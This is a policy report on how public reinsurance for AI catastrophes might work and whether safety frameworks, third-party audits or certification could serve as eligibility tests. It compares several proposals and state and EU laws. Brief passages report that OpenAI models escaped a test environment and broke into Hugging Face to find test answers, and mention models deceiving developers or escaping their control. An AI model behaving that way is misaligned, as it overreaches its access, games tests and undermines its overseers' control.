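# Safety frameworks, audits and certification as conditions for public AI reinsurance

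## How public reinsurance for AI would work and what an eligibility test is

In insurance, many customers each pay a small, fixed premium so that the few who suffer a loss can recover it. An insurer that has promised more than it could safely pay in a bad year buys its own cover from another company, a reinsurer. In public reinsurance, a government acts as the reinsurer and promises to pay the part of a loss above what insurers and the industry concerned can bear. This promise is often called a backstop. The United States has made such promises for terrorism and nuclear power plant accidents. As of December 2026, no government appears to run such a scheme for artificial intelligence, but several proposals would create one, and some would open it only to AI developers that pass a test of their safety practices.

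### One loss, four payers

Insurers divide a large possible loss into layers, each covering the part of the loss between two amounts, and assign each layer to a different payer. The lowest layer, the retention, stays with the party that caused the loss or its own insurer, much like the deductible on a household policy.

Writers on AI most often cite the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law on nuclear accidents, as an example of a layered scheme. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear power industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. Their paper sketches a similar scheme for AI, but its proportions are only illustrative and it gives no amounts. The worked example below therefore uses the nuclear figures, with an assumed retention of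 $50 million, to show how a $40 billion loss would be divided.

| Layer | Band of loss | Who pays | Share of a $40 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | first $50 million | the developer | $0.05 billion |
| Private insurance | $50 million to $500 million | the developer's insurers | $0.45 billion |
| Industry pool | $500 million to $13.5 billion | all frontier developers together | $13 billion |
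| Public layer | above $13.5 billion | the state | $26.5 billion |

Suppose an AI agent causes the loss by knocking out payment systems across a continent. The victims claim against the developer, which pays its $50 million. Its insurers then pay up to their limit, and the other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) contribute to the pool. The state pays only after that, and in a $10 billion accident it would pay nothing. The split also depends heavily on where the public layer begins. If the industry pool held $25 billion, the state's share of the $40 billion would fall to $14.5 billion.

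### Why private insurers stop well below $40 billion

Pooling works when losses strike customers independently, as house fires in different towns do. AI losses may not be independent. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that more than 80% of deployments rest on three model providers, so a defect in one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. If these rare losses are large enough, each new policy adds more catastrophe exposure than its premium can cover.

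Insurers also have few past claims to price from, and those few quickly go out of date. A shortage of claims alone need not stop them from estimating risk. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) notes that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. This proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. But reactors change slowly, and Trout concedes that the pace of AI is the better-founded worry, since a risk model based on last year's losses may not describe this year's systems.

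Insurers also do not know which models their clients run, for what purpose, or whether the controls that clients claim to have exist, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026) treats this as the most fundamental failure. Even after a breach, insurers might never learn whether AI had played a part, a claims head at the insurer AXA XL told a conference, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Fakti.bg's *Insurers argue over who will bear the risk of artificial intelligence*. Of the obstacles here, this lack of information is the one an audit could plausibly remove.

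In 2026, many insurers sought the right to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

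A filed exclusion is optional, though, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still in "silent" policies, which neither name AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the think tank RAND, examined insurers' filings and found that most of the market had declared no position, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The chief executive of Marsh, another broker, warned in October of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

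Policies that name AI have low limits. CSIS finds that they top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and the reinsurer Munich Re told the Journal that its own limit goes up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of total cover. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement it agreed to. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the filing's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

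The exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and private insurers may yet fill that gap. Trout and colleagues think cover reaching into the billions is achievable for these businesses by 2030. The case for a public backstop rests instead on larger losses. They expect virtually no private cover past about $50 billion, a figure they call a rule of thumb.

### What the promise does to the incentive to take care

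People have less reason to prevent a loss when somebody else pays for it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Private insurers counter it with retentions, lower prices for careful customers, inspections, and refusal to pay when a customer has been reckless. A state that only pays the top layer of losses does none of these things.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing the $40 billion loss, and a safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $40 million of expected loss a year, twice its cost, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. Under the tower in the table, with five developers sharing the industry pool equally, the developer would pay only $2.65 billion for the accident. The measure would then save it an average of $2.65 million a year, so the developer would not buy it.

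Without the cover, a developer may still not buy the measure. If it has only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, however great the damage, so the measure saves it only $10 million a year, which is not enough to make it buy. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the damage it causes, so the threat of liability does not fully deter it. The richest developers could perhaps absorb a $40 billion loss, but not one on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States roughly $16 trillion by the estimate Trout uses. Public cover therefore weakens an incentive that was already too weak, and how much harm it does depends on what the developer could have paid without it. It does help the victims, who in this example would otherwise have recovered a quarter of their losses.

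Researchers disagree about whether insurance can improve on that starting point. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout, who now works for a company that sells AI insurance but finished the research before joining it, answers that insurance has often reduced harm where the insured previously had too little reason to take care. That depends on the insurer having its own money at stake and checking what its customers do, which public schemes do not reliably ensure. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government a modest net revenue, but they call the federal terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

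In a real disaster the government would probably step in even if it had never promised to. By committing in advance, it can at least ask for something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or a premium. An eligibility test turns that request into a condition, so that cover is available only if the standard is met.

A voluntary eligibility test has the least influence on the firms with the least to lose. In the same example, if the state requires the $20 million measure for eligibility, the $10 billion developer faces a yearly cost of $22.65 million inside the scheme (the measure plus its remaining expected loss), against $20 million if it stays outside without the measure, so it stays outside. A developer with $15 billion to lose would join, because staying out costs it $30 million. These figures omit the premium and the developer's share of its rivals' accidents, which make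 joining less attractive, and the customers and lenders who insist on insurance, who make it more attractive. This limit on voluntary tests is one reason Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants the law to require developers to carry catastrophe insurance.

Making the scheme compulsory would also deal with adverse selection, in which the riskiest firms are the most eager to buy cover priced for the average firm. If one developer costs the scheme $10 million a year and another costs it $50 million, and both pay $30 million, the safer one has reason to leave. The price must then rise to $50 million for the one that remains. An eligibility test reduces the problem by excluding the riskiest firms, but those that pass still differ in risk, so the safest of them overpay if all are charged the same price.

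### A framework, an audit and a certificate

Proposals use the terms "safety framework", "audit" and "certification" loosely. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. In a third-party audit, an outsider compares what the developer does with a stated standard and reports the result. In certification, a certifier relies on a favourable audit to formally declare that the firm or system meets the standard, and the declaration is valid for a set period. A developer can publish a framework that nobody audits, and an auditor can report serious failings when no certificate is at stake.

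"Certified" can mean quite different things. The comparison of AI standards in Trout and colleagues includes the Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary and leads to no certificate. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does lead to one. It requires a firm to test reliability but sets no score that the system must reach. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires systems to meet benchmarks in quarterly evaluations. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for the company behind AIUC-1. An insurer can therefore infer from an ISO 42001 certificate that a management process exists, and from an AIUC-1 certificate that a system recently passed a test. AIUC-1 contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a public scheme for frontier developers could not adopt it unchanged.

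### The parts of an eligibility test

Any such test has to settle five matters:

- Who takes it. A pass for a company covers models it has not yet trained, while a pass for a model loses its meaning when the developer changes the model.
- The standard. A developer may have to keep its own published promises, obey a statute, or meet an outside body's technical requirements. Detailed requirements need constant revision, and general ones ("state of the art") give an auditor little to check.
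- The evidence. It can come from the developer's own statements, from an auditor or from the state. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of models, which no private evaluator could produce.
- How long a pass lasts. Insurance policies usually run for a year, and the models under them can change several times in that span.
- The consequence. Under a pass-fail gate a developer is either in or out, and everyone who is in pays one price. A softer scheme might respond to a poor result with a larger retention, a higher premium or a deadline for repairs.

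An eligibility test can become established without a law requiring it, as one did for electrical goods. US property insurers, worried about fires, founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. The laboratory wrote standards and tested products against them, and its mark became a practical condition of getting insurance. Building codes referred to it only later.

### Getting the test from the reinsurer to the developer

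A reinsurer contracts with insurers, not AI developers, so a state that wants to test developers through reinsurance needs some way to apply the test to them.

An eligibility test can work through insurance contracts if the state agrees to reimburse only losses under policies sold to developers with a valid certificate. Each insurer then has reason to ask for the certificate before it sells a policy, and to write the same condition into the policy, because otherwise it bears the loss itself. Trout and colleagues want private reinsurers to do something similar by pressing insurers to recognise certain standards and possibly to treat them as a minimum for cover. They also complain that reinsurers now tolerate lax underwriting. An insurer competing for a few very large customers may also be reluctant to turn one away.

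Alternatively, a legislature can write the test into law, so that it binds the developer directly whatever its policy contains. The legislature can then also fine developers that fail the test or make passing it a condition of a licence.

The industry pool complicates both routes. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the frontier companies it covers, which would enforce standards among its members. The companies being tested would then own the body that tests them. Trout thinks a mutual can still be independent enough because no single member controls its board, but he notes that US antitrust law would not let it exclude AI companies arbitrarily. The test would therefore need criteria that an excluded company could not call a pretext. The contract route is weakest when a very large company insures itself through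 a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent, because the developer then owns the insurer that has to demand its certificate. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way.

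## Proposals that tie access to public cover to safety compliance

Three published proposals would have the US government cover the largest AI losses, above layers of private insurance and industry money. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, refers to "adaptive eligibility criteria" but does not list them in his summary of the scheme. Trout and colleagues suggest a few things that a government might ask for in return. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper attaches no safety condition to the cover. Two drafts of federal AI law do set a detailed test, but they offer no cover to the developers that pass it.

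### How the three schemes share out a loss

Stetler would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, so firms with little to lose could not opt out. An industry-run pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover rare, extreme ones. His precedents include nuclear power, terrorism, crop and flood insurance, and medical malpractice.

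Stetler's pool serves a different purpose from the nuclear industry's, which pays only once private insurance runs out. If his pool covers only everyday losses, federal cover starts at a lower level of loss, and developers share less of the cost of a rival's catastrophe.

Trout and colleagues treat government cover as one of four ways to handle AI catastrophes, along with a mutual owned by the developers, bonds that pass catastrophe losses to investors, and special liability rules. They give government cover about a paragraph and leave a full discussion to a future paper.

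Allen wants a national database of AI incidents first. State and federal officials would then map which AI losses insurers exclude. Congress would need both to judge where a federal layer of cover should begin, or whether one is needed. Under his proposal, licensed private verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would make AI systems easier for insurers to inspect.

Allen also credits Trout and colleagues with a sketch in which private insurers bear roughly $500 million of an AI loss and an industry pool bears a sum in the low tens of billions, but the $500 million is their figure for nuclear losses. Neither paper, then, proposes a figure at which public money would start. The closest figure is in Trout's description of a current research project for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The project concerns disasters costing more than about $10 billion.

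The people behind these papers have a stake in the outcome. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance tied to its AIUC-1 standard. His co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which a backstop would protect, and staff of insurers and brokers that would sell the cover beneath it. Being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim in the report.

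Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, funded Allen's paper, which recommends that governments license IVOs. One of Trout's co-authors works for Fathom, and another is Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive whom Allen quotes repeatedly. Agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the authors had no ties to each other. Neither the preprint listing nor the journal page for Stetler's article shows a commercial affiliation.

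### What a developer would have to do

Stetler promises "modular oversight through adaptive eligibility criteria" in the abstract of his April 2025 preprint. This most likely means that whoever runs the scheme could revise the conditions as the technology changes, without going back to Congress. The abstract doesn't specify whether a condition would be a published framework, an audit or a test score, who would judge it, or whether a new condition would bind policies already in force. The phrase is absent from the abstract of the version published in the *Southern Illinois University Law Journal*.

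Stetler also wants to avoid a licensing regime, in which officials decide in advance which models may proceed. That is hard to reconcile with compulsory insurance. If the law forbids developers to operate uninsured, and insurers will sell the required policy only if the government reinsures it, then a developer that fails the government's criteria cannot operate, and the criteria work as a licence. The state could avoid this by keeping the compulsory amount small enough for private insurers to cover without government help. But then a developer that failed the criteria could keep operating without the federal layer.

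Trout and colleagues suggest that a government might obtain security requirements, transparency mandates and premium contributions in return for its promise of cover. The premiums could pay for programmes to manage disruption caused by AI. Only a security requirement could keep an unsafe developer out, since a developer can meet a transparency mandate by reporting honestly that its safeguards are poor, and a flat premium requires only payment. Trout and colleagues do not settle which of these would be a condition of cover, who would check compliance, or whether a developer that failed to comply would lose its protection. They leave more of the policing to the mutual.

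In the MATS project description, Trout says the government could either price each developer's risk carefully and require no extra security measures, or require the measures without trying to price the risk. It could insure the developers directly or reinsure their insurers. He is interested in better forecasts of AI catastrophes, so that the government can charge premiums that match the risk, an approach he had already taken in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He warns that a badly designed backstop would simply subsidise AI companies.

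Allen's backstop has a trigger but no eligibility test. He wants the statute to define the kind of model failure it covers, the total loss that activates the backstop, and the official who certifies that an event qualifies. In the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary certifies the attack, not the insured. Under a similar trigger, a developer with no safety programme would have the same protection as a careful one.

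Allen wants precise definitions because of the litigation over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The drug maker Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. An eligibility test would add a second possible dispute, over whether the developer was in compliance when the loss began. That could be hard to determine if a model had changed several times since its last audit, or if the harm had built up over months.

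Allen proposes that IVOs check AI systems against measurable standards. Their findings would inform private insurers and carry weight in court, much as the SAFETY Act of 2002 gives legal protection to vetted antiterrorism products. He does not make a favourable finding a condition of federal cover, and he says governments could adopt each of his recommendations on its own. A single clause could link verification to federal cover by having the government reimburse losses only where an IVO has verified the developer. Congress would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

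### Complete tests with no public cover attached

The most complete eligibility test now in use is AIUC's. According to Allen, the company insures only customers whose AI agents are certified under AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Every part of the test is settled, and a customer that fails it cannot get the cover it wants. But AIUC covers at most $50 million per customer, so its example shows that a private insurer can impose such a test for small losses. It is much weaker evidence that a public scheme could do the same for a handful of very large developers.

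The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that six House members from both parties released in June 2026, is aimed at those developers. It would apply to companies that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and again every six months. The IVO would verify compliance with the law, assess whether the developer's safety framework is adequate, and report any failure, deficiency or material weakness in the developer's controls. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million per day.

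A backstop could adopt nearly all of this, but it would still need a rule for which developers qualify for cover, because an IVO's report would only list faults of varying severity. If any deficiency disqualified a developer, almost none would qualify, since almost any thorough inspection of a large company finds one. If only a "failure" did, the verifier's choice of that word could decide who pays for a $40 billion accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, already objects to letting developers choose and pay their verifiers, and his objection would be more pressing with that much money at stake.

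Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes based on Politico's reporting from October 2026. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the department if it found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

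The report does not mention public cover. If Congress used the same threshold to decide who gets cover, a developer would qualify unless disaster were already close. That threshold suits an emergency power to stop a model, but an insurer wants to know about danger much earlier, while it is still building.

Fines and the loss of cover also affect different developers. The $10 billion developer in the earlier example would rather forgo cover than buy the safety measure, so threatening to refuse it cover would not change its decision. A single violation fined at the full $1 million a day would cost it more than the measure's $20 million within three weeks. For firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, the House draft would probably be a stronger incentive than an eligibility test, provided a regulator found the violation and collected the fine. Refusing cover matters more to developers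 whose customers, lenders or shareholders insist on insurance.

| Proposal | Who must comply | With what | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Frontier developers | Compulsory private insurance and "adaptive" criteria, unlisted in the abstract | Unnamed in the abstract | Presumably federal reinsurance |
| Trout and colleagues | Presumably frontier developers | Possibly security, transparency or premiums | Undecided | Undecided |
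| Trout's MATS project | Developers or their insurers | Security measures or a risk-based premium | Undecided | Undecided |
| Allen's backstop (CSIS) | No developer | No safety condition | An official certifies the event only | Nothing |
| AIUC's private insurance | Firms seeking cover for AI agents | AIUC-1 | Outside evaluators, quarterly | Private cover of up to $50 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large frontier developers | The law's duties and an adequate safety framework | Licensed IVO, every six months | Fines, with no public cover at stake |
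| Anthropic's draft bill (CNA) | Frontier developers | Testing, disclosure and outside evaluation | Registered evaluators | A court may halt the model, with no public cover at stake |

### Adapting the terrorism programme

Congress could also extend the federal terrorism reinsurance programme, set up under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Treasury asked in 2026 for information about cyber losses from terrorism. In reply, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the programme a useful model with the wrong structure for cyber risk (FDD, 2026). Congress created it to restore cover that insurers had stopped selling, whereas cyber insurers still sell cover but worry that one event could cause thousands of claims. Most cyber incidents are also not terrorism.

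AI has both problems to some degree, and the terrorism trigger also fits it badly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. No person had set out to attack or intimidate anyone, so even a far costlier accident of the same kind would probably fall outside the programme.

A copy of the programme would also lack a safety condition. According to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay a deductible based on their premiums before the government pays most of the remaining losses. Neither duty concerns how well a policyholder protects its building. When total losses fall below a set threshold, Treasury recovers its money through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums,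 so customers who had nothing to do with the loss help pay for it. Allen prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry concerned pays, although elsewhere in his paper he calls for a backstop modelled on the terrorism act.

Carpenter and colleagues want to copy only the terrorism insurance programme's annual data call, in which Treasury writes a detailed disaster scenario and insurers must estimate what they and the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses above $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

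An AI version would help a government decide where its layer should begin and how much it might have to pay. It would help far less with eligibility or individual premiums, because the cost of a scenario does not show which developer is most likely to cause it.

There is still little demand in Washington for public cover. Kalinich told a congressional committee in July 2025 that correlated AI losses strain ordinary insurance, and asked for a national policy framework. Browne Jacobson's *Aon Calls For National AI Regulation Framework* (2025) describes his testimony but mentions no request for a backstop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026 that the government should not give AI developers the liability exemption he said they were seeking, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. A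 backstop differs from an exemption because developers would remain liable and victims could still claim. But a free backstop would move much of the cost of a catastrophe from developers to taxpayers, which is close to what Bessent opposed.

Allen describes no comparable scheme in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In China, four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. The guidelines aim to speed up adoption, and Allen mentions no safety condition.

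### The argument that no backstop is needed

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the premise of all these schemes is weak. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and that a few insurers have begun to sell cover that names it expressly. Cyber insurance also started small and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want each kind of liability considered separately, so that trouble insuring one kind does not lead people to doubt that the others can be insured.

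Allen answers that most of his recommendations only supply information, which would help speed the arrival of the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect. If they are right, he argues, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

That is true of a backstop that Congress has prepared but not enacted. But once the backstop is in force, it creates moral hazard even if nobody ever claims, and any eligibility test would cost developers money every year. Staging the backstop is the better part of Allen's answer, because Congress could then drop the plan if the map of exclusions showed that private insurers were filling the gap.

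A run of years without a claim would do little to settle whether optimists or pessimists are right about the risk, because both should expect a decade without a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 0.2% chance a year of causing one, there is about a 90% chance of none in ten years.

The two sides may also have different losses in mind. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that insurers expressly cover, those left unnamed in older policies, those that insurers exclude, and those beyond the reach of conventional private insurance. A risk falls into the last group when losses are not random, claims arrive together, or someone causes the harm on purpose. Abraham and Sharkey could be right about the other three groups, and there could still be a case for a backstop for the last one.

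Their cyber example is also less reassuring for very large losses. FDD (2025) proposed federal reinsurance for cyber risk because premiums swing widely, gaps in cover persist, and some companies have stopped buying the insurance. Even if the $16.6 billion is a full year's premiums, it is less than half the $40 billion loss in the earlier example.

Private investors might cover some of the top layer instead. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. They expect the bonds to push developers towards tougher safety standards, so investors would decide who qualifies. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, doubt that bonds can supply much of the cover. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5%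 of cyber cover. Investors would also need someone to assess the developer before they buy, so bonds cannot replace standards and audits.

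## Using existing AI laws and codes as the eligibility standard

Someone has to decide what counts as a careful developer, whether a government or bond investors fund the top layer. A public scheme could require compliance with existing rules instead of writing its own standard. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. The European Union has a code of practice on how companies can comply with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

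Using existing laws as the eligibility standard would take little extra work, because developers already have to obey them and public officials are already responsible for enforcing them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because the developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. But legislators wrote these laws mainly to make developers explain their practices, while an insurer needs to tell good risks from bad ones.

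### What the four texts require

The state laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training by the developer. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply beyond them, and the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

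California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must register from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. A scheme that opened in December 2026 could therefore use only California's rules and the European code as working standards.

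The fourth text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
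| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue floor |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a filing every two years | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly filing | Set acceptable risk levels, evaluate models, apply safeguards, report to the EU's AI Office |
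| Risk in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same | Large-scale harm from the most capable models to health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society or the EU market |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No company audit, but outside evaluators must test the model, with exemptions |
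| Who enforces | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, with the same limits as New York in the Senate-passed text | European Commission under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Only Illinois requires an audit

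New York's enacted law does not require frontier developers to obtain third-party audits, although Allen's paper for CSIS states that both New York and Illinois do. A large developer in New York must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. It could presumably disclose that none did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included a third-party audit and that the final act dropped it, which may explain the mistake. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also treats Illinois as the only one of the three states with an audit requirement.

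Illinois sets some standards for auditors' independence, although CSIS claims that neither state does. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer still picks and pays the auditor.

CSIS is right that Illinois does not license auditors, and roughly right that audit results carry no legal consequence. A bad report triggers no automatic penalty, but a redacted copy goes to the attorney general, who can seek a fine from a developer that has broken its own framework. Under the text the Senate passed, failing to commission the audit is also a violation.

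Because the CSIS paper is wrong about New York, a public scheme that based an eligibility clause on it would expect audit reports under two state laws but get them under only one, from 2028 at the earliest.

### Keeping a promise and reaching a standard

Under SB 53, a large developer chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must explain how it sets them. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own safety framework, so the framework has more force than a voluntary pledge. But no official has to decide whether the framework is adequate.

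Suppose two developers run the same test, which measures how often a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. Developer A promises not to release any model that helps in more than 10% of attempts, and Developer B sets its limit at 50%. If A then releases a model that scores 12% and B releases one that scores 45%, only A has broken its framework. A pass-fail eligibility rule based on SB 53 would refuse cover to A, even though its model is safer.

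A duty to reach a stated level of safety would set the limit in the law or in the terms of the cover. If that limit were 10%, both developers would fail, and B could not pass by having promised less. A reinsurer would then know something about the model itself and could compare applicants.

Legislators had reasons not to write such limits. There is no agreed way to convert a test score into a probability of disaster, and a number in a statute would go out of date between legislative sessions. California's legislature said that it wanted more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Even that ban would have been awkward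 as an eligibility test for insurance, because courts usually decide what was unreasonable after the harm has occurred.

The European code goes further than the state laws but sets no numerical limit on risk. According to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies must decide for themselves before deployment how much risk they will accept, and must apply appropriate and proportionate safeguards where possible. But the AI Act also obliges them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission has grounds to object if a company sets a level that is far too lax. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

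There is still a case for using developers' own frameworks, because a published framework gives a reinsurer something definite to hold the developer to. The reinsurer could read it before granting cover and write that version into the contract, so that a weaker version published later would not count. It could also refuse a framework like B's. Someone would then have to judge which frameworks are adequate, as the licensed verifiers in the House draft would. This means the scheme would be setting its own standard, though each applicant's framework would be a useful starting point.

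State fines give developers only a modest reason to keep expensive promises. The safety measure in the earlier example cost $20 million a year. A California developer that promised the measure and then dropped it would owe at most $1 million per violation, and SB 53 does not specify whether a year without the measure is one violation or several. In New York, the penalties would exceed the cost of the measure only after eight violations, each fined at the maximum.

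### What compliance would tell a reinsurer

A clean record under SB 53 would mean that a developer had published a framework and had not been caught violating it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That slightly understates the law, which protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a reinsurer would have to get them from the developer.

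Incident reports are also less useful to an insurer than they sound. Catastrophes are too rare to base prices on, so an insurer would learn most from near misses. But according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so many near misses no longer have to be reported.

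A reinsurer would want to hear about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but California law might not require OpenAI to report it. The break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the reporting duty would apply only if the incident fell into a category for models that deceive their own developer. The deception must undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions.

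New York adds an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, so a reinsurer could check in minutes whether an applicant has filed. The statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office may write rules that require more safety information, which could make its list more useful to insurers.

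The audit under Illinois's SB 315 would produce much better evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk towards requiring them to show that their processes work. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer publishes a redacted copy, and a reinsurer could ask to see the full report before granting cover.

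But the audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and related duties. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a separate section, so an auditor could finish without checking whether the developer had reported every incident. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible, so Developer B could receive a clean report despite its 50% limit.

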